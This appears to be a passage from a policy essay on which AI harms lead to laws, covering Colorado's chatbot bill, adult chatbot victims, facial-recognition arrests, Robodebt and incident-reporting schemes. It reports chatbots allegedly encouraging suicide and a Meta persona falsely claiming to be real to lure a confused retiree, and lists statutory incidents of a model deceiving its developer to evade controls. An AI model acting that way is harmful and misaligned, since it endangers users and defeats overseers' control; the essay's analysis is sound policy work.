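The Miami Herald's *Colorado Senate approves bill regulating AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Montoya thought the change gave companies too much power to decide whether they needed to act. She argued that companies should keep products off the shelves if they couldn't stop them from exploiting children. Healthier Colorado (2026), a health advocacy group that backed the bill, argued that the standard ignores cost and gives companies no deference.

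"Technically feasible" is stricter than "reasonable" in one way, because a company can't excuse itself by arguing that a safeguard is too expensive. Competitors will also struggle to argue that a safeguard is impossible if one company already uses it. But no one can fully control what a chatbot generates, and the company that built it knows far more than a prosecutor about what is feasible. A court, not the company, would make the final decision, though a family might wait years for it.

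A Republican amendment to clarify the standard would have required the attorney general to define "technically feasible measures" by regulation, but Colorado General Assembly records show that it failed. The House also voted 40 to 23 against banning chatbots from encouraging minors to withhold information from a parent or trusted adult, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Amendment to Report of the Committee of the Whole* (2026). Adam's Law contains a similar rule.

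Opponents won some changes. They had warned that a draft referring only to "minor account holders" would leave out children who used an adult's account, and the enacted version also covers other minor users. In the Senate, Kyle Mullica, whose district includes Montoya's home, cited Juliana's death while arguing for an amendment that requires chatbots to shut down sexual conversations with minors. He was not one of the bill's four main sponsors, but his amendment passed. He also voted for a separate, unsuccessful amendment to address Montoya's concern about feasibility. He told reporters he was sorry that she still opposed the bill.

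The sponsors' case was partly about timing. Camacho said the state could not let another year pass without acting. Mabrey suggested that Governor Jared Polis, a technology investor who had often opposed stricter regulation, might veto anything stronger. Mabrey hoped to return to the subject under the next governor. A parent who testified beside Montoya responded to this argument in Slow Tech Revolution's *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead*. In that parent's experience, legislators who promise to strengthen a weak law then say they have only just passed one and must wait.

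California is a counterexample, because its legislature replaced SB 243's rules for minors within a year. But California's governor had publicly promised to work on another bill, and Polis had made no such promise in Colorado.

The Senate passed the bill 24 to 11 on 11 May 2026. The House accepted the Senate's amendments and passed the final version 42 to 22 the next day. Montoya asked Polis to veto it, but he signed it on 29 May, and it takes effect in January 2027. On the day he signed it, its supporters issued a statement, Healthier Colorado's *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026). The title's claim is hard to defend now that California has passed Adam's Law, which includes audits and limits on daily use.

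### Did Google help write it?

Critics of the Colorado bill argued that technology companies had written it. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that bills in Colorado and five other states closely resembled Oregon's chatbot law but added similar exceptions. The bills restricted families' ability to sue, and all except the Georgia bill exempted chatbots built into another service, which might have included some of Meta's and Google's. Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii.

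The resemblance is good evidence of coordination but much weaker evidence that Google wrote Colorado's bill. Camacho told The Colorado Sun that his bill incorporated parts of other states' measures, which would explain some shared wording but not why six bills departed from Oregon's in the same ways. Google did not comment on its role. A vice president at the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen any model bill, but that Google had been consistent about what it wanted from legislators.

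Camacho said openly that the sponsors had worked with companies on a bill the companies could reasonably implement, and that it was narrow enough for them to comply without changing how they operated in other states. Such consultation is normal and can prevent impractical rules, so the fairer complaint is that it was lopsided. The parent who wrote for Slow Tech Revolution claimed that the sponsors had never brought Montoya into the conversation, although she knew better than most people how such a product could fail.

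Companies also did not get everything they might have wanted. Transformer warned in March that the exception for chatbots inside other services could benefit Meta. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* later excluded social media platforms from its exception for such chatbots.

Advocacy groups write bills too. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model text endorsed by more than 70 organisations, treats chatbots as products whose makers should answer for harm. Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, California's vetoed bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators rarely have enough staff to draft technical rules from scratch, so outside groups will probably keep drafting them. This would be less of a problem if legislators had to disclose who supplied each passage, because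 readers could then judge an exception partly by whether its author stood to benefit.

### What a family's support shows

Parent groups testified on both sides of Colorado's bill. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1263* (2026) for the House hearing lists the state's parent-teacher association and a coalition against sexual assault in favour, Montoya and the National Parents Union against, and no AI company among the witnesses. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, who had told Transformer that some of the bills' limits on protecting minors were a "technical loophole", testified in favour.

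One supporter cited a test in which two advocacy groups posed as minors and chatted with Character.AI bots for 50 hours. The groups recorded a harmful interaction every five minutes on average. This finding is a good reason to regulate the product, but people on both sides of the argument already agreed that it was dangerous.

Bereaved parents disagree as well. Megan Garcia praised SB 243, although several safety groups thought it too weak. CTV News' *California enacts first US law requiring AI chatbot safety measures* quotes her as saying that the law ensured companion chatbots could no longer speak to children about suicide. The statute requires only a protocol for preventing such content, which can fail.

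The Raines called Adam's Law "a serious and much needed step forward". Their support is evidence that they preferred the bill to having no bill, and that its drafters had probably listened to them. They did not get everything they had asked for, since the law lacks the automatic cut-offs in their complaint and makes parental notice optional in an emergency. Their support is also not evidence that the measures will work for other children. Parents know better than others what happened to their own child, but they usually know no more than anyone else about false alerts or the legal meaning of "reasonable".

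Montoya's opposition needs the same caution, since she may be wrong that Colorado's law is worse than nothing, especially as the state had no chatbot rules before. But her objection is informative, because a grieving parent has strong reasons to welcome a law that responds to a child's death. She rejected this one and pointed to a particular phrase, so legislators should at least examine that phrase.

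Families who dislike a bill are unlikely to let it be named after their child. This selection effect means that victim-named laws will nearly always seem to have the family's approval. Colorado's law has no victim's name, so a count of named laws would leave out both the law and Montoya's objection.

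## Which people harmed by AI have no law?

Both people with an AI law named after them, Brooke Curry and Adam Raine, were 16 when they were harmed. No adult seems to have one. Yet police have wrongly jailed adults because of facial-recognition software, governments have used automated systems to demand money that people did not owe, and families blame chatbots for several adults' deaths. Some of these cases led to settlements, inquiries or new rules, even without a named law.

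### Adults who died after using chatbots

Zane Shamblin, 23, had recently finished a master's degree in Texas when he died by suicide in July 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that November, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him during an hours-long conversation. Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2025. His mother, Stephanie Gray, alleges that ChatGPT became his confidant and then an "unlicensed therapist", and romanticised death, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*.

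These allegations closely resemble the Raines'. All three families sued the same company, and all describe a general-purpose chatbot, growing emotional dependence and replies that encouraged suicide. The claims remain unproven. Gordon's case also has a campaigner. 404 Media's *'Tell Everyone:' A Man Died by Suicide After Talking to ChatGPT* describes his former partner's efforts to warn people about AI. The most obvious difference between these cases and Adam Raine's is age.

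Age seems to have more effect on whose story people hear than on whom a bill protects. Ohio's House Bill 524 would penalise developers whose models encourage self-harm, whatever the user's age. But Ohio Capital Journal's *Ohio lawmakers want AI companies held liable for bot-encouraged suicides* (2026) tells Raine's story at length and covers Shamblin and Gordon in a single sentence. Oregon's law also covers adults, although a story about Raine helped prompt it. Its sponsor told OPB that chatbots would have to remind everyone, "not just kids", that they are artificial, and refer any suicidal user to help.

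But adults usually get weaker protection. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) shows that some states require regular reminders only for minors, while others require them hourly for minors and every three hours for adults.

There are good reasons to exempt adults from some safeguards, but not from all of them. A two-hour daily limit that seems sensible for a 14-year-old would be intrusive for a 40-year-old, and an adult may reasonably object to a company alerting relatives. But a chatbot that encourages suicide is dangerous at any age, and some adults are at least as easy to deceive as a teenager.

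### The Senior Chatbot Protection Act

Thongbue Wongbandue was a 76-year-old retired chef who had come to the United States from Thailand and had never regained his mental focus after a stroke. In March 2025 he left his home in New Jersey to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot with the persona of a young woman. Horwitz (2025) reports in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* that the chatbot had repeatedly assured him it was real and had given him an address. He had told it about his stroke and his confusion. While hurrying to catch a train in the dark, he fell and injured his neck, and he died three days later.

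His family had tried to stop him. His wife hid his phone, and his son called the police, who said they could not make him stay. His daughter told Horwitz that her father would probably not have gone if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. Meta declined to comment on his death.

Meta changed its rules after Horwitz asked about an internal document. It removed passages that allowed chatbots to engage in romantic role play with minors but kept those that allowed it with adults. Romantic chats with minors are worse, and the questions about the document, rather than the death, may have prompted the change. Still, reporting on a 76-year-old's death led to new protection only for minors. Four months after he died, the same persona was still suggesting in-person meetings to a Reuters journalist.

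Senators Mark Kelly and Jim Justice introduced a bill on chatbots and older people on 23 July 2026. The announcement from Kelly's office, *Kelly Introduces Bipartisan Senior Chatbot Protection Act*, mentions "a cognitively impaired 76-year-old New Jersey man" but doesn't name him. It also cites FBI figures showing that Americans over 60 lost more than $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025. That total covers far more than chatbots, so it doesn't show how often chatbots harm older people.

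Despite the bill's title, most of its protections cover users of any age. Under the U.S. Senate's *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026* (2026), companies would have to ensure that a chatbot:

- discloses that it is AI at the start of each conversation and at reasonable intervals in long ones
- never falsely claims to be human or a licensed professional
- warns users not to rely on it alone for major decisions about health care, money, wills or guardianship
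- refers users in a crisis to help, and gives no advice on self-harm or on changing medication.

Companies would also have to take reasonable steps against designs that exploit memory loss, encourage excessive reliance or make users feel guilty for leaving. They would need clear consent before training AI on a user's information.

Each year companies would report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the National Institutes of Health, broken down by age group where the companies already know users' ages. But the bill says only that the FTC "may" define such an incident, so the reports could mean little if the agency never does.

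The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the main rules, with penalties of up to $50,000 for each knowing or reckless violation. A company would usually get 60 days to fix a first violation. Families would get no new right to sue, though they would keep their existing claims.

The bill's ban on claiming to be human fits Wongbandue's case very well. Its disclosure rule fits less well, because his chat already had an AI notice at the top, which soon scrolled off the screen. The exchange was about a thousand words long, which may have been too short to trigger a second reminder. The bill doesn't specifically forbid a chatbot from flirting with a confused person or inviting them to visit.

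The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee. The American Medical Association supports the bill, according to its *National Advocacy Update* (2026), but the bill tracker LegiScan (2026) listed no further action by late August. In August, a Senate committee advanced four bills to protect children from chatbots and addictive design, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

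A month is too short to judge whether this contrast reflects favouritism towards children, though it looks that way. The GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, was introduced in October 2025 and took about six months to reach the unanimous committee vote that Tech Policy Press describes. The comparison will be more informative if the seniors' bill is still pending well into 2027.

### Arrests after facial-recognition matches

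Facial-recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database and returns the most similar faces. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, after software matched a blurry security-camera image to an old driving-licence photo of him. They held him for about 30 hours.

In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed, again after a false facial recognition match. The *New York Times* reported that she was the sixth person known to have been wrongly accused in this way, and that all six were Black. By early 2025 the *Washington Post* had found at least eight such wrongful arrests. The true number is probably higher, because a suspect may never learn that the police used the software.

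Williams campaigned for change and testified before Congress. In 2024 Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed to bar its police from arresting someone based on a match alone, or putting a matched person in a photo line-up without other evidence. The police also agreed to review earlier cases in which they had used the software to get arrest warrants. Woodruff's lawsuit failed in 2025, although Detroit's police chief had announced tighter rules soon after her case became public.

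The settlement's rules address Williams' case more directly than most victim-named laws address the cases that led to them, because the rules concern the exact mistake the police made. But they cover only one city. About fifteen states had laws limiting police use of facial recognition by the end of 2024, and Michigan does not seem to have been among them. None of those laws is widely known by a victim's name.

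### Benefit and fraud-detection systems

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a computer system called MiDAS in 2013. For about two years, it compared claimants' records with employers' records and often treated a discrepancy as fraud without any employee checking. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took money from people's wages and tax refunds. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the fully automated findings and reversed 93% of them. In all, the agency falsely accused about 40,000 people.

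Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made a simpler mistake. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then lost her job. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing and properly claimed benefits. The government would then ask her to repay benefits unless she could prove she had earned nothing in those fortnights, sometimes with payslips from years before.

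Neither system used the kind of AI behind chatbots, and Robodebt's central error was arithmetic. Both are still relevant because an official could also mistake a modern AI system's output for proof.

Around the end of 2016, Michigan's legislature passed an unnamed law that barred the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer had found a discrepancy in someone's income. The state's highest court later allowed claimants to sue over violations of their constitutional rights, and Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million. Australia's government conceded in court that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and agreed to a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. In 2023 a royal commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel". The government agreed to another settlement, worth A$475 million,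 in 2025.

The Robodebt commission heard from mothers who blamed the scheme for their sons' suicides. One of the sons, Rhys Cauzzo, was 28. Australia sometimes names laws after victims, as with Carly's Law of 2017, which concerns adults who deceive children online. But no well-known law is named after a victim of Robodebt, despite the enormous publicity it received. One reason may be that the scheme affected more than 400,000 people, so no individual case was needed to show that there was a problem.

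### Elaine Herzberg

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. News organisations around the world reported it as the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. The employee meant to supervise the car was looking at her phone.

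Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests, and Uber settled with the victim's relatives within two weeks. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The supervising employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The investigators recommended that the federal road-safety regulator require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads. The regulator did not do so at the time, but in 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

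Herzberg's case is strong evidence that coverage alone doesn't decide who gets a law. It involved a death, a famous company and a clear technical failure. But the quick settlement may have removed one reason for her relatives to campaign, and prosecutors had an individual to blame.

### How many people are affected?

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate implies

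800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000

people a week. OpenAI gave no breakdown by age, but most of its users are adults, so most of these people presumably are too. The laws and the best-known cases therefore concentrate on a minority of the users at risk.

The 1.2 million figure is not a count of people ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been suicidal anyway and told the chatbot because it was available. Some may have felt better afterwards or sought help. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so even a small error rate could change the total a lot. The same person can appear in many weeks, so multiplying by 52 would not give the number of people in a year.

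The number of deaths among users is also a poor measure of a chatbot's harm by itself. About nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year. If ChatGPT's users had the same rate, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. To find out whether it increases or reduces suicide, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use it.

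The estimate is more useful for showing how many people a failure could affect. If ChatGPT gave a dangerous reply to 1% of the 1.2 million, 12,000 people a week would receive one. OpenAI reported that its updated model behaved as intended in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The remaining 9% can't be applied to ordinary users, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test.

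The figures for other harms are not directly comparable. The figure of eight wrongful arrests from facial recognition is a minimum, while MiDAS's 40,000 false fraud findings are close to a full count, because the state had a record of every decision and had to review them. This is part of the reason MiDAS looks thousands of times more harmful than facial recognition. Nobody has a similar record of the job applicants or tenants whom software wrongly rejected.

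### Colorado's two AI laws of 2026

On the afternoon of 5 May 2026, a Colorado Senate committee considered two AI bills: the chatbot safety bill, HB 26-1263, and SB 26-189. The second replaced the state's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system disadvantages people because of a characteristic such as race or disability. Comparing the bills reduces the influence of differences between states, since both had the same legislators and governor.

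Colorado's 2024 law was the first of its kind in the country. It required companies to use reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and health care. Companies also had to run a risk-management programme, assess their systems every year and report any discrimination they found to the attorney general, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains.

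None of this took effect. Legislators postponed the law to June 2026, and *Big Tech wins in delay of Colorado's AI transparency bill* (Axios, 2025) presented the delay as a victory for technology companies. A federal court temporarily blocked the law's enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Legislators introduced SB 189 four days later.

The new law dropped the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the annual assessments. From January 2027, companies must instead tell people when they use an automated system in an important decision. Someone who is turned down can get a plain explanation within 30 days, correct false data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies usually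 get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement.

Most of these individual rights resemble ones in the 2024 law, so the main loss was the preventive duties. Those duties mattered because discrimination is hard for one person to see. A disabled applicant can ask why a company rejected her, but she will not learn from the answer whether its software rejects disabled people more often than others. An annual assessment could have found such a pattern without a complaint.

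The new law leaves existing civil-rights law against discrimination in place. Vivek (2026), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, notes that both developers and the businesses that use their systems can be liable under civil-rights law. But a victim has to suspect discrimination before she can sue.

Colorado's hearings on automated decision-making and chatbots were very different. Of the 23 witnesses listed in the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), the automated decision-making bill, 21 represented organisations, including unions, hospitals and business groups. Less than three hours after that hearing began, Cynthia Montoya, whose daughter Juliana Peralta had died at 13, testified about the chatbot bill, according to the General Assembly's records. The Colorado Senate Democrats based their argument for SB26-189 on a hypothetical "someone" denied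 housing or a job in their statement *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

The harm with a publicly known victim got a stronger law than the harm without one. This looks like selection, but the votes complicate that explanation. SB 189 passed 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, by much wider margins than the chatbot bill. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and a disability-rights coalition testified for it. Nobody at the Senate hearing testified against it, though ten witnesses wanted changes.

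Organised interests explain much of this. After attempts to amend the 2024 law failed, the governor set up a working group, and legislators adopted its proposal almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Supporters of the 2024 law may have accepted the compromise because a court had already blocked that law. EPIC, a privacy group, still objected that the compromise removed important safety and testing requirements.

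No company or group had registered to lobby against the chatbot bill when The Colorado Sun covered its introduction in February. Representative Sean Camacho said he brought the bill because constituents told him that chatbots had sexually groomed their children. The same article mentioned the lawsuit over Austin Gordon's death but called him only "a Colorado man". According to the Colorado General Assembly, the enacted bill's suicide protocol covers users of all ages, so it would apply to someone like Gordon, but most of the bill's other duties protect minors.

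A victim's story did not automatically help the bill either. The Denver Gazette removed information about Juliana Peralta from an article about the bill after her mother made clear that she strongly opposed the legislation. An editor's note still named them both and reported the mother's opposition, but the article no longer included their story. News coverage can therefore include less about victims whose families disagree with the proposed remedy.

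According to Vivek's official review of the session, Colorado also passed a bill requiring operating systems to signal a user's age to apps. Three bills restricting the personal data that police and other agencies could obtain failed, and the governor vetoed a bill against using surveillance data to set individual prices and wages. Laws on children's safety were easier to pass, but legislators also restricted health insurers' use of AI in deciding whether to cover treatment, which helps patients of any age.

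### Exceptions for children in federal plans

Members of Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws, a step lawyers call pre-emption. President Trump's executive order of December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a single national standard. It criticises Colorado's 2024 discrimination law, saying the law could force AI models to produce false results.

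According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, the order asks officials to propose legislation that would override state AI laws, except those on certain subjects. It lists child safety first among these exceptions, with others including data centres and state governments' own use of AI. The order makes no such exception for laws protecting adults harmed by chatbots or people wrongly rejected by software.

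The exception may protect less than it seems to, because it limits only the proposed legislation. The order also creates a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatens some of their federal funding. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues in *President Trump’s AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* that the order does not keep the administration's promise to exempt child-safety laws.

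Children's advocates seem to have won the promise through political pressure. Tech Policy Press describes it as a concession after two attempts at pre-emption failed in Congress, following a backlash from those advocates, artists and state lawmakers. Artists received a promise about copyright at the same time. This suggests that organisation matters as well as sympathy, since artists are adults and most have not suffered a tragedy.

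In June 2026 the White House offered to support laws on children's online safety and on unauthorised digital copies of people in return for blocking state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). A bipartisan House draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September Senate negotiators were considering a broader deal, which would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A general duty of care could help adults too, depending on how Congress wrote it.

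An exception for children also gives state legislators a reason to write laws about children, even when a harm affects everyone. Such an exception would probably protect Adam's Law, because nearly all its duties concern minors. Oregon's protections for adults and Colorado's rules on automated decisions would be harder to defend. State laws could then continue to focus on children even if legislators cared equally about victims of every age.

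### Why do some cases lead to laws?

The table compares the main cases.

| Person or group | Age | Death | Blamed by victims or families | Legal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooke Curry | 16 | No | Teenager who made the pictures; platforms | Named law; guilty plea |
| Adam Raine | 16 | Yes | OpenAI | Named law; lawsuit |
| Sewell Setzer III | 14 | Yes | Character.AI | Unnamed law; settlement |
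| Juliana Peralta | 13 | Yes | Character.AI | Unnamed law, which her mother opposed; lawsuit |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Yes | OpenAI | Lawsuit |
| Austin Gordon | 40 | Yes | OpenAI | Lawsuit |
| Thongbue Wongbandue | 76 | Yes | Meta | Unnamed federal bill |
| Elaine Herzberg | 49 | Yes | Uber | Settlement; test driver's conviction |
| Robert Williams | Early 40s | No | Detroit police | Settlement with new police rules |
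| Porcha Woodruff | 32 | No | Detroit police | Failed lawsuit; new police rules |
| People accused by MiDAS | Adults | Not established | State of Michigan | Unnamed law; settlement |
| People billed by Robodebt | Adults | Families blame it for suicides | Australian government | Settlements; royal commission |

Age is the explanation that best fits the chatbot cases. The allegations about Raine, Shamblin and Gordon are similar and involve the same product, but only Raine, who was 16, has a law named after him. Two named laws are very little evidence, though. Four of the ten individuals in the table were minors, so if two of the ten were chosen at random, both would be minors about 13% of the time. The ten are also not a random sample, since they all got enough attention for their names to be known.

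Whether someone died explains less. Curry survived and has a law, while five of the seven people who died have neither a named law nor a law that their case clearly prompted. The five include Juliana Peralta, because Camacho cited several constituents. A death, especially a child's, probably helps to get a hearing, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a law.

Having an identifiable company to blame does not guarantee a law, as Herzberg's and Gordon's cases show. The lack of an identifiable victim or culprit may matter more. People wrongly rejected by hiring software often don't know that a company used it, let alone who built it. This may partly explain why algorithmic discrimination has no equivalent of Adam Raine.

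Governments can remedy harm without a new statute. A police force can change its own rules, and a benefits agency can switch off a system and repay people. Courts could also handle the Robodebt cases together because the same faulty calculation affected everyone. These remedies often came years late, but they reduced the need for a law. Existing remedies are a weaker explanation for the chatbot cases, because the Raines had also sued under older law and California still passed a new one.

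Opposition influences what passes, but it can't explain everything either. Business groups opposed both Adam's Law and Colorado's 2024 law. One of them, the American Innovators Network, opposed the California bills, as ArcaMax reported, and sought changes to SB 189. The difference may be that legislators find it easier to resist such groups when a bereaved family on the other side is asking for something specific.

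These explanations overlap, and there are too few cases to separate them. The most useful new evidence would be an adult's family asking for a named chatbot law in a state that had already passed one for a child. If legislators accepted the same safeguards but refused to cover adults, age would look much more important than the strength of the evidence or the lack of a company to blame.

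## How could lawmakers find the harms that make no headlines?

Incident reporting requires or allows people to record harms as they occur, whether or not they reach the news. Aviation and child protection have relied on it for decades. California and the European Union (EU) have created several such schemes for AI, but most would probably miss the death of an ordinary adult who used a chatbot.

### Who has to report AI incidents?

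Adam's Law creates two channels for learning about harms. One is for outsiders, such as parents or teachers. From 1 July 2027, a company that lets children use its chatbot must give them a way to report incidents involving a risk to a child. Eichen and Leong explain that a company that excludes children is exempt from this duty and most of the others. The reports go to the company, and the enacted text, as reproduced by GovBuddy, does not require it to count them, publish them or pass them on.

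By January 2028 the attorney general must also open a channel for consumer complaints about companion chatbots. The channel is broader than most of the law because complaints aren't limited to harms to children. Senator Steve Padilla's office described the bill as requiring an incident mechanism "overseen by the Attorney General", but the text gives the attorney general no specific role in the reports that companies receive.

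A company must tell a parent about a child's death but need not tell the state, so the state might hear of the death only if the parent complained or sued. An earlier draft would have let qualified researchers study anonymised data from the audits, according to the California Legislature's analysis, but the final law does not.

California's other scheme, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is for much larger disasters. It has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

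The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

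A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One person's suicide after talking to a chatbot would not normally fit any of the four.

Members of the public can also report incidents, through the confidential portal on Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, according to the text at Counsel Stack. Its yearly summary, first due on 1 January 2027, covers only incidents it has reviewed, so a report from the public could be left out without being read. CalMatters (2025) reported that journalists can't request the original reports, which go to legislators and the governor, sometimes with trade secrets removed.

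The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold. Its definition of a serious incident, which the European Commission (2025) quotes in draft guidance, covers cases where an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a single death, which could include a suicide.

In the European Union, whether a company must report a harm caused by AI depends on the product. Companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must report serious incidents to national authorities. The Commission originally expected this to begin in August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains the reporting duty, but the duty has little to apply to until those dates. The law firm Pinsent Masons counts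 incident reporting among the delayed rules.

An ordinary chatbot is more likely to come under a separate duty on the most powerful general-purpose models. That duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A voluntary code explains how to comply. Companies that follow it have 10 days to tell the EU's AI Office about a death if they reasonably suspect their model was involved, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They later add a root cause analysis, including the outputs that led to the death.

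But the company has to learn of a death before it can report it, and a user who dies stops logging in, just like one who loses interest. Under the code, companies should let users and third parties report incidents, and should monitor media reports and incident databases, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). If no newspaper covers a death and no relative contacts the company, it may not know there is anything to report.

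### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone. Editors check the submissions and group the reports about each event into one incident. Most of the reports are news articles, partly because the editors need a public source. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that automatically scans news articles.

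Both databases are useful for showing that a failure has happened before, but they cannot show which harms journalists overlook, because their entries come mostly from news coverage.

Some arithmetic shows why independent sources matter. Suppose that companies know of 60 deaths linked to chatbots, coroners know of 40, and eight deaths are on both lists. If the two lists are independent, the coroners' share of the companies' cases should match their share of all cases. The estimated total is then

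60 × 40 ÷ 8 = 300

Now suppose both lists came from newspapers. They would share more deaths, perhaps 30, and the same formula would give a total of only 80. Together the lists would contain 70 different deaths and look almost complete, because both had missed the same cases.

The EU's draft guidance on high-risk systems is meant to align its incident monitoring with the OECD's, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. If that means shared definitions, researchers could compare compulsory reports with press-based ones and measure what the press misses.

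However, compulsory reports can make a company that monitors its product closely look more dangerous than one that doesn't. American carmakers have had to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems since 2021. Of the 392 such crashes in the regulator's first release, 273 involved Teslas. Tesla had many cars with these systems on the road, but its cars also sent crash data to the company automatically, while some rivals heard about a crash only when a customer complained.

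Voluntary reporting can miss most harms. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies on the side effects of medicines found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. AI harms may be reported even less often, because doctors know they can report side effects, while a victim's family may never have heard of the attorney general's complaints channel.

### Child death review teams

Child death review began in Los Angeles in 1978, and every American state now has some form of it. A team starts with death certificates or coroners' files, so it doesn't need a journalist or a campaigning parent to bring it a case. Doctors, police, social workers, prosecutors and health officials bring their agencies' records to a private meeting. They work out what happened, decide whether anyone could have prevented the death, and recommend changes. Most states also enter the details in a shared national database.

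Teams in Arizona reviewed 95% of the state's child deaths between 1995 and 1999 and judged 29% of them preventable. Such reviews can also correct official statistics. A study of child deaths in Colorado in the 1990s found that death certificates identified only about half of the deaths from abuse and neglect.

Some teams review every child's death, while others review only suspicious or unexpected ones, and most don't review deaths past the age of 18. Teams can also overlook a new cause. Even a thorough review could miss a chatbot's role if nobody asks whether the teenager used one, or if the police never unlock the phone. Teams usually can't make anyone respond to their recommendations, and there seems to be no national figure for how many are adopted.

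### Coroners' reports in England and Wales

Coroners in England and Wales investigate deaths at any age, including suspected suicides. If an investigation reveals a risk that other people will die, and the coroner believes someone should act, the coroner must send a prevention of future deaths report to a person or organisation with the power to do so. The recipient has 56 days to describe what it will do or explain why it will do nothing. The chief coroner publishes most reports, along with any responses.

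A coroner used this power after the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a large amount of material about self-harm online. The coroner concluded in 2022 that this material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way", and wrote to the government and to companies including Meta and Pinterest, suggesting separate platforms for adults and children. Her case was already famous, but the procedure would have been the same for a child whose death had received no publicity.

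Coroners can't force a recipient to act, and there is no fine for ignoring them. Richards and colleagues studied coroners' reports about medicines from 2013 to 2022 and found that 51% of the expected responses were not publicly available. Some recipients may have sent replies that were never posted, so the response rate could be higher than this suggests.

Coroners opened about 37,000 inquests in 2023 but issued only about 570 reports. Many deaths have no wider lesson, but some coroners write far more reports than others, which suggests that the choice also depends on the coroner. Inquests can also be slow. Molly Russell's finished almost five years after she died.

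### Accident investigators

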